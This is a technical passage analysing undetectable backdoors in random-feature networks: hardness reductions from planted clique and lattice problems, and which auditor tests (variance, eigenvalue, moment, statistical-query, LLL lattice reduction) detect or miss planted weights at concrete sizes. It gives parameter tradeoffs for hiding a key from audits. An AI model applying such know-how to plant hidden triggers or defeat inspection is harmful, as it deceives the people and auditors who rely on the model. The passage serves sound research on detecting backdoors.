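Berthet and Rigollet gave the first such reduction to a polynomial-time detection problem in 2013, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite them for the hardness of sparse PCA. But that reduction concerns tests that must work for every noise distribution in a broad class resembling the Gaussian. The auditor of a random-feature network has an easier task, because honest weights are exactly Gaussian and a test can use that fact. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel's *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018) handled exactly Gaussian noise, but in the sparse range its argument covered only signals θ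 below about d²/m.

Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, closed most of the remaining gap. One of their two reductions has four steps:

1. Write the graph as a square table of 0s and 1s, and hide it inside a slightly larger random table. This supplies the diagonal entries that a graph lacks.
2. Replace each entry with a random real number, using one distribution for 1s and another for 0s. The two distributions are chosen so that randomly scattered 1s become standard Gaussian noise, while a clique's solid block of 1s becomes Gaussian noise with a slightly raised mean.
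3. Mix the columns with a random rotation. Rotated Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, but the block's raised mean turns into extra variance that the clique's rows share.
4. Copy each row, with probability d/K, to a random position in a table with D rows. Drop the other rows and fill the gaps with fresh noise.

The m columns of the final table are the vectors. If the graph had a clique, about d of their D coordinates carry a hidden common signal.

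The random choice in step 4 makes the number of affected coordinates and the strength θ vary slightly from run to run. The result therefore strictly covers only a trainer who randomizes the key's size in the same way. Brennan and Bresler's other reduction handles a fixed size and strength, but only for much sparser keys, with d below about m^(1/6).

That second reduction is also more robust. Even if someone found a fast algorithm for all cliques larger than N^(1/3), a large improvement on the current √N, sparse PCA would remain just as hard for keys with up to about m^(1/9) coordinates, provided that smaller cliques stayed hard to find.

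The quasi-polynomial search for cliques doesn't carry over to sparse PCA either, because the reductions turn clique problems into sparse PCA problems, not the reverse. Brennan and Bresler show that if quasi-polynomial algorithms can't find a hidden group of nodes that is only slightly denser than the rest of the graph, they also fail on sparse PCA with slightly weaker signals.

### The region where detection is hard

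Translated into the notation for networks, Brennan and Bresler's first reduction makes detection hard if

d ≪ √m, m ≤ D and θ ≪ d/√(m log m),

where "≪" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to zero as the network grows. (Their intermediate lemmas seem to support a bound on θ that is smaller by another factor of √(log m). The bound as printed does hold for the much sparser keys of the other reduction.) Up to logarithmic factors this is the best possible result, because a known polynomial-time method, semidefinite programming, detects the planted direction once θ is larger than about d/√m.

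Goldwasser and colleagues state a much larger region and attribute it to Brennan and Bresler. They allow m proportional to D, any d up to √D, and any constant θ. The two regions nearly agree when d is close to √D, where the correct upper bound on θ shrinks only logarithmically, but they differ greatly for sparser keys. If m = D and d = D^(1/4), for example, the correct bound falls roughly as D^(−1/4), while the stated one stays constant.

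Choudhary and colleagues, who extend this kind of planting to pre-trained classifiers, state a tighter condition, θ ≪ d√(log D / m), but this limit is still larger than the proven bound by a factor of about log m. The condition is also too loose at the upper end of the key sizes they allow, since with d = √D and m = D it permits a constant such as θ = 2, which a simple eigenvalue test detects.

The clique assumption may matter less than it seems for networks of moderate size. Brennan and Bresler cite a statistical limit of about √(d log D / m), below which no test can reliably detect the planted direction, however long it runs. With D = m = 10,000 and d = 10, this limit is about 0.10, while the clique assumption implies that detection is hard only for signals below about 0.03. With d = 100, the two numbers are 0.30 and 0.33. Both formulas leave out constants, so the comparison is rough, but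 it suggests that a weak enough signal in a network of this size goes undetected mostly because there is too little data. d must be well above (log m)² before there is a sizeable range of signals that a slow test could detect but a fast one could not.

### Column variances and the largest eigenvalue

Two elementary tests show why the printed region is too large. Let D = m = 10,000 and θ = 1.

An auditor can compute the variance of the 10,000 first-layer weights attached to each input coordinate. Honest weights have variance 1, and the estimate has a standard error of √(2/m), or 0.014. If the key has d nonzero entries of equal magnitude, the weights at those coordinates have variance 1 + θ/d. With d = 10 this is 1.1, about seven standard errors too high. The largest chance deviation among 10,000 honest coordinates is usually around four standard errors, so the auditor can identify the ten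 key coordinates. The auditor can then work out the relative signs of the key's entries from the correlations between the weights at those coordinates.

Unequal entries wouldn't help the trainer. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so at least one coordinate must have variance at least 1 + θ/d.

With d = 100, the variance of a key coordinate is 1.01, only 0.7 standard errors above 1, so the test fails. In general, the test works only when θ is above roughly 2d√(log D / m), which is 0.6 for d = 10 and 6 for d = 100.

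The largest-eigenvalue test ignores sparsity altogether. The auditor forms the matrix (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, which estimates the covariance of the weights, and computes its largest eigenvalue. One might expect a value near 1 for honest weights, but with so many coordinates the noise alone pushes it up to about (1 + √(D/m))², which is 4 when D = m. The planted direction becomes visible only if θ is larger than √(D/m). The largest eigenvalue then moves to about

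(1 + θ)(1 + D/(mθ)).

For D = m the critical value is θ = 1, so a key with d = 100 and θ = 1 is exactly at this threshold. With θ = 2 the eigenvalue would be about 4.5. This is easy to distinguish from 4, because random variation changes the eigenvalue by only about 0.01 in a network of this size.

The trainer can't rely on θ = 1 being safe, because the border depends on the width. If the client orders 40,000 features instead of 10,000, the border drops to 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is then 2.25 for honest weights and 2.5 for planted weights with θ = 1. The matching eigenvector also points roughly towards the key, with a squared cosine of about 0.6. This network has m = 4D and a constant θ, so it satisfies every condition in the printed lemma, but a standard linear-algebra routine detects the backdoor.

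### The price of a sparse key

A trainer who changes fewer coordinates must use a weaker signal, because the same total variance spread over fewer coordinates would be easier to detect in each one. A weaker signal requires a longer perturbation. The table shows this trade-off for D = m = 10,000, with θ at its upper limit of d/√(m log m). The last column gives the perturbation length at which the key's contribution to the variance, λ²θ, equals the variance of an ordinary input.

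| Coordinates touched, d | Ceiling on θ | Length λ needed for the paper's guarantee | Length λ at which λ²θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.7 |

The last row is already at the edge of the hard region, which requires d to be well below √m = 100. A careful trainer would stay below all of these upper limits, so would need even longer perturbations.

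These lengths are large compared with the data. An input of length 1 with 10,000 coordinates has typical entries of about 0.01. A perturbation of length 30 on 10 coordinates changes each of them by about 9.5, nearly a thousand times the typical entry, and one of length 3 on 100 coordinates changes each by about 0.3. In the cosine construction, by contrast, a sparser key is also shorter, with length 2√d.

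### A faint trace inside the hard region

Even in the region where Brennan and Bresler's result applies, the ReLU backdoor falls short of white-box undetectability as Goldwasser and colleagues define it. Their definition requires every fast test to have negligible advantage, but Brennan and Bresler conclude only that the advantage tends to zero, and Choudhary and colleagues assume only this.

A better proof could not close this gap, because a simple test has a small but measurable advantage. The auditor sums the squares of all mD first-layer weights. Planting raises the expected total by mθ, and the total's standard deviation is √(2mD), so the shift is θ√(m/2D) standard deviations. When θ is small, this gives an advantage of about 0.28·θ√(m/D), which is slightly under 0.01 for D = m and θ = 0.03. For the advantage to be negligible, θ would have to be negligible too, and the planted direction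 would then contribute nothing unless the perturbation were extremely long.

The planted clique problem has the same weakness. Planting a clique of K nodes in a graph of N nodes adds about K²/4 edges, so counting edges gives an advantage of roughly 0.28·K²/N, or about 0.07 for 50 nodes hidden among 10,000. Ghosal and colleagues therefore assume only that fast algorithms have an advantage of at most one third.

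In practice the trace is very weak. With D = m = 10,000, d = 10 and θ at its upper limit, an auditor who only summed squares would need about 17,000 networks from the same trainer to see a deviation of three standard errors. The printed lemma also allows a constant θ, which makes the trace much stronger. At θ = 1 and D = m, the sum of squares alone gives an advantage of about 0.28, regardless of the network's size or how many coordinates the key uses.

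## Reductions from lattice problems to the planted cosine weights

The undetectability of the cosine backdoor has firmer support than that of the ReLU backdoor. Anyone with a fast test that could tell planted cosine weights from honest ones, even with a small but non-negligible advantage, could build a fast quantum algorithm that solves two lattice problems on every lattice. Bruna and colleagues proved this in 2020. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, gave a second reduction that needs no quantum computer.

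### Two problems about lattices

A lattice is the set of all points formed by adding whole-number multiples of d independent vectors, which together are called a basis. Every lattice has many bases, and it is hard to tell from most of them how short the lattice's vectors can be. For example, (4, 7) and (7, 12) have lengths 8.1 and 13.9, but they generate every point of the plane with whole-number coordinates, so the shortest non-zero vector has length 1. An old and fast method finds the shortest non-zero vector in two dimensions, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it for every lattice in many hundreds of dimensions.

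The backdoor relies on approximate versions of this task, with an approximation factor α:

- **GapSVP.** Given a basis and a length t, decide whether the lattice has a non-zero vector no longer than t, or whether all its non-zero vectors are longer than αt. If neither holds, any answer counts as correct.
- **SIVP.** Find d linearly independent lattice vectors, none longer than α times the smallest length at which such a set exists.

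Both problems get easier as α grows. If α is exponential in d, the LLL algorithm of 1982 solves them in polynomial time. If α is a fixed power of d, the known algorithms for arbitrary lattices take far more than polynomial time.

The proof for the backdoor needs the approximation factor α to be larger than d. Complexity theorists don't expect GapSVP to be NP-hard at such factors, because beyond about √d there are short certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. The evidence that GapSVP is hard at these factors is therefore mostly that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed.

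### Learning with errors and its continuous version

In the learning with errors problem (LWE), which Regev introduced in 2005, someone picks a secret list s of d whole numbers modulo q. They publish many random lists a, each with the value ⟨a,s⟩ + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. For example, if q = 97, s = (5, 31) and a = (40, 17), the inner product is 727, which is 48 modulo 97, so an error of 1 gives 49. The task is to find s or, in the decision version, to tell the published values from uniformly random ones.

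Gaussian elimination could find s from about d equations if they had no errors, but it fails on noisy equations because it combines many of them, and their errors add up until they are too large to recover s.

CLWE replaces the lists of whole numbers with Gaussian vectors y, and the secret list with a secret unit vector v. The label is

z = γ⟨y,v⟩ + e modulo 1,

where e is a Gaussian error of width β. In the backdoor, γv is the key, γ sets how densely the layers are packed, and β sets how thick they are.

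### How a detector would find short vectors

Bruna and colleagues adapted a method that Regev had devised for LWE. Suppose someone has a fast detector for CLWE and wants short vectors in a lattice. They proceed as follows:

1. Draw many lattice vectors from a very wide Gaussian distribution. This is easy as long as the vectors may be exponentially long.
2. Take a point x near the *dual lattice*, which consists of all points whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. Then x = u + w, where u is in the dual lattice and w is a short unknown offset. For any lattice vector p, the numbers ⟨p,x⟩ and ⟨p,w⟩ agree modulo 1, because ⟨p,u⟩ is whole.
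3. Add a little Gaussian noise to each p, so that it no longer visibly belongs to a lattice, and label it with ⟨p,x⟩ modulo 1. After rescaling, these are CLWE samples, and their secret direction is that of w.
4. Shift x slightly in different directions and run the detector each time. The changes in its output reveal w, and therefore u.
5. Use this procedure for finding nearby dual points inside Regev's quantum algorithm. It returns fresh lattice vectors from a Gaussian that is narrower by a factor of about γ/√d.
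6. Repeat from step 2 with the fresh vectors.

The condition γ ≥ 2√d comes from the fifth step. Under this condition, each round at least halves the width of the Gaussian, so a number of rounds proportional to d brings it down from an exponential size. If γ were well below √d, the vectors would get longer with each round and the proof would fail.

The rounds must stop when the lattice vectors become so short that hiding their structure in step 3 would take more noise than β allows. The vectors are then longer than the shortest possible set by a factor of about d/β, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller β makes the layers thinner and the key more reliable, but the proof then needs GapSVP or SIVP to be hard at a larger α, which is a stronger assumption.

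Bruna and colleagues state the condition on γ for Gaussians with variance 1/(2π). For first-layer weights with variance 1, the condition means that the key must have length at least 2√d/√(2π), or about 0.8√d. Goldwasser and colleagues chose a length of 2√d, which is about 2.5 times the minimum.

A much shorter key would also be unsafe in fact, because it would leave a trace in the variance of the weights. For a key of length L and very thin layers at the half-integers, the variance of the weights along the key's direction is approximately

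1 + 8π²L² · exp(−2π²L²).

The excess over 1 is 14% at L = ½ and two parts in ten million at L = 1, where an auditor who knew the direction would need tens of trillions of first-layer vectors to detect it. The number of vectors needed grows exponentially with L², so it is polynomial in d if L grows like √(log d) and exponential in d if L is proportional to √d.

### A route without quantum computers

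Step 5 has no known classical replacement, so this proof turns even a detector that runs on an ordinary computer into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. If quantum computers could solve those problems and ordinary ones could not, the theorem would not show that the backdoor is undetectable.

Gupte and colleagues avoid this by starting from LWE. Their conversion is simple enough to describe in full:

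1. Divide each public list a by q, which puts its entries between 0 and 1, and add a little noise to fill the gaps between multiples of 1/q.
2. Add a random whole number to each entry, with probabilities chosen so that the result follows a Gaussian distribution. The secret consists of whole numbers, so the label doesn't change modulo 1.
3. Rotate all the vectors by the same random rotation, so that the secret points in a random direction.

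The result is CLWE with γ proportional to the length of the secret, so the secret must be short. This is a minor obstacle because cryptographers already knew how to convert LWE with arbitrary secrets into LWE with short ones. The Gaussian in step 2 must also be wide enough to look uniform modulo 1, which increases γ by a further factor of about √(log d).

Sparse secrets more than make up for this factor. Gupte and colleagues reduce ordinary LWE to LWE in which only k entries of the secret are non-zero, and the errors grow only by a factor of order √k, whatever the total number of entries. If the non-zero entries are ±1, the secret has length √k, so γ is about √(k log d). If k is a small power of d, the key can therefore be far shorter than the minimum of 2√d in Bruna and colleagues' proof and still be undetectable in polynomial time.

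A secret with k nonzero entries out of d holds only about k·log₂(d/k) bits, so the original LWE problem must be small enough for its secret to fit. A shorter key is therefore hidden by a smaller LWE problem. Omitting the rotation would also confine the key to k coordinates, much as padding confines it to a few inputs in the cosine construction, but the same limit applies.

In 2013, Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues gave a classical reduction from GapSVP to LWE. Together with the conversion, it shows that the cosine backdoor is undetectable if GapSVP is hard for ordinary computers. But the reduction shows only that LWE with d unknowns is at least as hard as lattice problems in about √d dimensions. For d = 1,000, that is about 32 dimensions, where a laptop can easily find the shortest vector.

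### From labelled vectors to unlabelled layers

The network's first layer contains vectors without labels, so the last step in the chain is the selection described earlier, which keeps only the CLWE vectors with labels close to ½. If the labels are random, the same selection leaves ordinary Gaussian vectors, so an algorithm that distinguishes pancakes from Gaussian vectors also solves CLWE.

The selection discards samples and makes the layers slightly thicker. If the labels may miss ½ by about δ, the layers have thickness √(β² + δ²), and roughly one sample in 0.4/δ gets an acceptable label. With β = δ, a final thickness of 0.0001 requires drawing about 5,600 labelled vectors for each one kept, or 56 million for a network with 10,000 features. The number of samples is polynomial as long as 1/δ is, so the proof still works. Snoogle doesn't need this selection, because it knows the key and can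 sample the layers directly.

### What the worst-case assumption adds

The planted clique conjecture concerns random graphs. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, but nobody has shown that an algorithm for random graphs would help with the hardest graphs. Finding planted cliques could therefore be easy even if the general problem is hard.

Because of the lattice proof, Snoogle doesn't have to worry that its method of drawing keys for the cosine backdoor produces mostly weak ones. A detector that worked for any non-negligible fraction of random keys, even one in a million, would be enough to find short vectors in every lattice, including those designed to be difficult. The proof also limits detectors to the negligible advantage that the definition of white-box undetectability requires, which the ReLU construction can't do.

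Researchers have reasons to study Gaussian pancakes besides backdoors, because other results depend on them. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) mentions their use in public-key encryption and in proofs that certain learning tasks are hard.

A worst-case proof is still only as good as its assumption. A post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) gives ring-LWE, a more efficient variant of LWE, as an example. In 2012 Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev based its security on the worst-case hardness of problems on ideal lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. According to the post, attacks have since weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now recommend relying on them. The theorem remains true, but it gives much less assurance that ring-LWE is secure. The cosine backdoor relies on the hardness of problems on arbitrary lattices, so these attacks don't affect it.

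### Why the theorem gives no safe size

Like the definition of undetectability, the theorem applies only as d grows, and the losses in the reductions make it a poor guide to any particular size. Aggarwal and Jin (2026) point out in *Time vs Success Probability Tradeoff for SVP and BDD* that the classic reductions guarantee only subexponential hardness for LWE, even if worst-case lattice problems take exponential time.

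The reduction gives little evidence of security at moderate sizes because its approximation factor, d/β, is too large. For a key on 100 coordinates and layers of thickness 0.0001, the factor is about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, LLL usually finds a vector within a factor of about 1.02^d of the shortest, which is about 7 for d = 100, so the lattice problem in the proof is trivial at this size.

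The full theorem requires very thin layers, which make the lattice problem easier still. In the earlier example with a width of about D³ and margins as small as m⁻⁶, the deviations had to be below about D^(−19.5). If the key uses d = √D coordinates, this is d⁻³⁹, and the approximation factor is at least d⁴⁰. For a million inputs and a key on 1,000 of them, that bound is 10¹²⁰, while LLL typically achieves a factor of about 4 × 10⁸. By this rough calculation, d would have to reach about 20,000, and D about 400 million, before LLL could no longer solve the lattice problem.

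This doesn't prove that an auditor can find the backdoor at these sizes, since a detector might be harder to build than the lattice algorithm it would imply. Cryptographers face the same problem when they choose key sizes for encryption, and they address it by estimating how much computation the best known attacks require. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme based on LWE without extra structure, uses between 640 and 1,344 dimensions based on such estimates. A trainer who wanted a backdoor with a definite level of security would need similar estimates for pancakes.

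### The assumption in December 2026

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal version of its model Claude. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, far faster than anyone had expected.

The algorithm exploits the symmetry of *module lattices*, whose coordinates come in blocks. In the simplest case, with a single block of four coordinates, a lattice that contains (a, b, c, d) also contains (−d, a, b, c). Encryption schemes use this symmetry to save space and time. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks had ignored the symmetry and treated such lattices as no easier than generic ones. The new algorithm shows that they are easier when the blocks are extremely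 large.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of academic and industry cryptographers, received the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives a running time of about n^(poly(r)·log n) for r blocks of n coordinates each, where poly(r) is some polynomial in r. This is quasi-polynomial in n when r is fixed. An arbitrary lattice has no symmetry to exploit, which amounts to having as many blocks as dimensions, and the polynomial in the exponent then removes any gain.

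CIRG also relays Anthropic's statement that it found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice cryptosystems, and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice cryptosystems, structured or unstructured. The cosine backdoor falls in the unstructured category because its proof starts from arbitrary lattices and its first-layer vectors are drawn independently, with no symmetry between their coordinates. The new algorithm therefore does not break the backdoor's assumption.

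每日天使 (2026), in *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, a Chinese account that lists the four papers, gives the title of the first as "Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices". In an integral lattice, all inner products between vectors are whole numbers, and no block symmetry is required. Any lattice with rational coordinates becomes integral when scaled up by a suitable factor, so an algorithm that was fast on all integral lattices would be fast on practically all lattices. That would contradict what Anthropic and CIRG report, so the speed of the paper's algorithms must depend on some further restriction.

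The other three papers strengthen the foundations of cryptography based on unstructured lattices. As 每日天使 summarizes them, the first gives a quantum reduction from finding a nearly shortest vector to LWE. Combined with the conversion of Gupte and colleagues, this should let the backdoor's security rest on a third lattice problem, if the parameters of the two reductions are compatible. The second proves that SIVP and LWE are equivalent for quantum algorithms when the errors are small. The third builds public-key encryption from GapSVP by a classical argument.

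The US standards agency NIST (2026) said on 3 December, in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The two main lattice standards use module lattices with blocks of 256 coordinates. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against their smallest versions. This is reassuring for encryption but only indirectly relevant here, because the backdoor doesn't use module lattices.

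US agencies also announced that week that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies didn't publish the discoveries. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from their advice that the problem lies with elliptic curves and sees no sign of new concern about the lattice standards, which the NSA wants users to adopt faster.

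Progress on arbitrary lattices has been slower. *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in 2^(0.7314n+o(n)) Time* (Gao, Feng and Hu, 2026) lowered the proven classical time for finding an exact shortest vector in n dimensions from about 2ⁿ to about 2^(0.73n), which is still exponential. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves unstructured LWE in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), slightly less than exponential, if either the errors are smaller than any power of n or the modulus q is larger than any power of n. This excludes the usual worst-case proofs for LWE with a polynomial modulus, which assume larger errors. Even where the algorithm applies, it is far too slow to give a polynomial-time detector.

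In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Mind the Gap?* had used the hypothesis to show that finding the closest lattice point takes exponential time, even approximately, so that result is no longer supported. But the result concerned constant approximation factors, and the backdoor needs factors that grow faster than d. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential classical attacks that build on the refutation, which also target structured lattices.

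Two recent claims would have overturned the assumption if they had been right. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) presented a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE that would have solved GapSVP and SIVP on all lattices for approximation factors of about n^4.5, but withdrew the claim within days because of an error. In 2026, Daniel Simon proposed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which asks for a hidden shift between pairs of numbers held in quantum states. LWE reduces to this problem (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025, *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*), but the numbers involved are so large that the best established algorithm for it doesn't beat classical attacks. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted Simon's proposal by proving that his algorithm discards information it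 would need, which means a better analysis couldn't fix it (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026).

If a future quantum algorithm worked on arbitrary lattices, Bruna and colleagues' theorem would no longer support the claim that the backdoor is undetectable, and an auditor with a large quantum computer might be able to detect the planted weights. The classical reduction would still apply, so an auditor with only classical computers would have no polynomial-time test as long as GapSVP stayed hard for those computers.

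## What an auditor's tests on the cosine weights find and miss

The lattice theorem implies that no fast test can detect the planted weights, but only for large d and only if its assumption holds. For a network of a given size, one can calculate directly how well particular tests would perform. The standard statistical tests miss the planted weights by an enormous margin, but some less standard methods find them, especially in small networks.

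### Means, variances and higher moments

Let L be the length of the key and t the component of a first-layer vector along the key's direction. For thin layers, the planted density of t is the ordinary bell curve multiplied by a ripple:

1 − 2cos(2πLt) + 2cos(4πLt) − …

The ripple repeats every 1/L, which is 0.16 for a key on ten coordinates (L = 2√10). When an auditor averages a slowly varying function of the weights, the peaks and troughs cancel almost completely.

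Testing the mean finds nothing, because the layers are symmetric about zero. The variance along the key's direction exceeds 1 by about 8π²L²·exp(−2π²L²), as in the earlier discussion of short keys. With L² = 40 the exponent is −790 and the excess is about 10⁻³³⁹, so even an auditor who knew the direction would need around 10⁶⁷⁹ first-layer vectors to detect it. The variance is exactly 1 in all other directions, so the covariance matrix is effectively the identity. Eigenvalue tests and tests of single columns, which catch some ReLU keys, therefore find nothing here.

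Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about spectral defences, which look for unusual directions in a model's internal data. These work against some backdoors planted by poisoning the training examples, but one that worked against the pancakes would also solve CLWE.

Higher moments do no better until the degree is enormous. Take the polynomial of degree j that a statistician would use to isolate the j-th moment, scaled to have variance 1 under honest weights. For even j, planting shifts its average by about

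2 · (2πL)ʲ / √(j!) · exp(−2π²L²).

For the same key, this is about 10⁻²⁶² at degree 100 and 10⁻²⁷ at degree 1,000, and it reaches one thousandth only around degree 1,400. A general polynomial of that degree in ten variables has about 10²⁵ coefficients. General-purpose comparisons like those Collins and colleagues ran in 2026 would therefore probably find no difference.

The variance does reveal a key that is too short, because its layers are too widely spaced. Bruna and colleagues use this in an algorithm that computes the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix and checks whether any is an outlier. If L grows as dᵉ with e below ½, the algorithm takes about exp(d²ᵉ) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which is less than exponential in d. It works for both thick and thin layers.

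### A sharp test that needs aiming

An auditor who suspects a particular vector κ of being the key can test it by averaging cos(2π⟨g,κ⟩) over the first-layer vectors g. Honest weights give zero, with a standard error of 0.007 for 10,000 vectors. Planted weights give about

−exp(−2π²r²),

where r is the distance from κ to the key or to its negative, whichever is nearer. The average is −1 at the key itself and −0.17 at distance 0.3. At distance 0.5 it is lost in the noise, and at distance 1 it is three billionths. So the auditor has to guess a vector of length 6.3 to within about 0.4, and a wrong guess gives no hint of which way to move.

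If the auditor knows which ten coordinates the key touches, a graphics card could try every possible key in hours, since there are only a few hundred billion. With a key on 100 coordinates, the number of guesses exceeds 10¹⁷⁰. An auditor with unlimited time could still finish the search and expose the backdoor.

### Bounds on whole classes of tests

A statistical-query algorithm submits a bounded function and receives the function's average under the unknown distribution, to within a stated precision, without seeing individual samples. The cosine test above is one such query. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, point out that spectral methods, moment and tensor methods, and many kinds of local search also fit this description. They proved lower bounds for this class of algorithms without relying on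 unproved assumptions.

Their general result covers any distribution that is Gaussian except along one hidden direction. If its first r moments along that direction match the Gaussian's, a statistical-query test needs either a number of samples that grows like d to a power proportional to r, or a running time exponential in some power of d. The layers in their own pancakes are spaced unevenly so that the moments match exactly. The backdoor's evenly spaced layers leave an extremely small mismatch. *On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights* (2025) states a version of the bound that allows approximate matching.

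Bruna and colleagues directly proved a bound for evenly spaced layers. They consider exponentially many possible keys, every two at least 45 degrees apart. The planted distributions for any two of these keys are almost uncorrelated, so one query can rule out only a few keys. The number of queries must therefore grow exponentially with d. In the ten-coordinate example, the theorem applies to any query precision coarser than about 10⁻⁸⁵, and matching that precision by sampling would take 10¹⁷⁰ vectors. But the exponential contains an unspecified constant, so the theorem gives no useful number of queries for d = 10.

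These bounds don't follow from the lattice theorem, because they also cover statistical-query algorithms that query the average of a function nobody could compute in reasonable time.

Other papers treat other families of algorithms:

- **Low-degree tests** compute a polynomial of low degree in the samples. Brennan, Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues showed in 2021 that they are almost equivalent to statistical-query algorithms. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) concerns tests that compare a polynomial with a threshold.
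- **Sum-of-squares algorithms** solve a series of convex relaxations that become stronger and slower as their degree rises. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) has the first bound for degrees that grow with the dimension, though only slightly slower than √(log n) in n dimensions. It assumes exactly matching moments, so it does not literally cover the backdoor's layers.

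All of this is weaker evidence than a reduction, because an algorithm outside the listed families may succeed where they fail. The standard example is learning a parity function, where each label says whether the sum of certain secret input bits is odd or even. When the labels have no noise, Gaussian elimination finds the secret bits quickly, yet statistical-query, low-degree and sum-of-squares methods provably fail. A reduction relies on an assumption, but it covers every algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of, and this difference turned out to matter for the pancakes.

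### Lattice reduction on very thin layers

Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, studied pancakes whose layers have zero thickness. In the simplest case, with two layers, the best known fast algorithm needed well over d² samples, and researchers believed this could not be improved. Low-degree methods provably fail with far fewer than d² samples. Sum-of-squares methods provably fail with far fewer than d^(3/2) and are conjectured to fail with far fewer than d². Zadik and colleagues used the LLL algorithm to find the hidden direction with d + 1 samples, and proved that no method can reliably find it with d − 1.

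Independently, Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, found a similar algorithm that tolerates a little thickness. Applied to the backdoor, the idea runs as follows:

1. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation c₁g₁ + … + c_{d+1}g_{d+1} = 0, and the auditor can compute its coefficients.
2. Taking the inner product with the unknown key gives c₁n₁ + … + c_{d+1}n_{d+1} = 0, where each nᵢ is the inner product of gᵢ with the key. These are half-integers, so twice each of them is a whole number.
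3. LLL searches for whole numbers that satisfy this equation.
4. With the nᵢ known, the key is the solution of an ordinary system of linear equations.

If the layers have some thickness, the whole numbers satisfy the equation only approximately, and unrelated whole numbers may also satisfy it by chance. With d + 1 vectors, the method then works only for layers thinner than about 2^(−d²), up to a constant in the exponent. Diakonikolas and Kane use 2d vectors, which satisfy d separate relations. A chance solution would have to fit all of them, so the method works for layers up to about 2^(−d) thick, again up to a constant in the exponent.

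The statistical-query bounds still hold, because they weaken as the layers get thinner and become vacuous at zero thickness. The lattice theorem also holds, because it requires a thickness of at least one over some polynomial in d, which is far more than 2⁻ᵈ for large d. Both papers describe LLL's success as a feature of nearly noiseless problems. Zadik and colleagues say that noise of inverse-polynomial size would break their algorithm.

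For a network of fixed size, though, "polynomially thin" and "exponentially thin" are not different things. With d = 10, 2⁻ᵈ is about 0.001, ten times the layer thickness of 0.0001 used in earlier examples. A rough estimate shows where LLL should stop working. Suppose the auditor gives it r first-layer vectors, restricted to n coordinates that include all of the key's. In a suitably scaled lattice, the hidden pattern of whole numbers is shorter than any vector expected by chance, by a factor of about

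(0.24/β) · (β√n / L√r)^(n/r),

where β is the layer thickness. LLL can usually find it if this factor is above 1.02ʳ. For β = 0.0001 and r = 200, that holds when the key touches all of up to about 60 coordinates. Stronger and slower lattice-reduction algorithms would go further. This is a heuristic of the kind cryptographers use for a first guess at key sizes, and a trainer would want a much more careful version before relying on a particular d.

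Thin layers make the key reliable even for inputs with small margins, but they also make lattice reduction easier. Only a larger d eases this tradeoff, and it requires changing more of the input.

### What the untouched coordinates are worth

The proof for a padded key guarantees only the difficulty of the d-dimensional problem, regardless of the total number of inputs D. This guarantee can be weak. For a network with 64 inputs and a key on ten of them, it is only the difficulty of the ten-dimensional problem.

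The estimate above suggests that if the layers were 0.0001 thick, LLL would only just find the key from all 64 coordinates, even if the auditor didn't know which ten matter. If the trainer made the layers 200 times thicker, at 0.02, LLL would fail on the full vectors but should still work on the right ten coordinates. There are about 1.5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose ten coordinates from 64. At a hundredth of a second for each, trying them all would take one core almost 50 years, or a thousand cores less than three weeks.

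An auditor may not need to pick out exactly the ten key coordinates. If the layers are 0.005 thick, LLL should work on sets of 20 coordinates, and a random set of 20 contains all ten about once in 820,000 tries.

*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* gives a simpler search for keys whose non-zero entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. The search tries every choice of coordinates and signs, and checks whether the inner products fall into layers. For 64 inputs and ten key coordinates, there are 1.6 × 10¹⁴ candidates. At a thickness of 0.0001, the search needs only 26 first-layer vectors by the paper's formula, whereas the covariance method needs a number that grows like D to a power proportional to d. Goldwasser and colleagues draw the key's direction uniformly at random, so its entries take arbitrary values and this search doesn't apply. A trainer who simplified the key to plus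 and minus signs would lose that protection.

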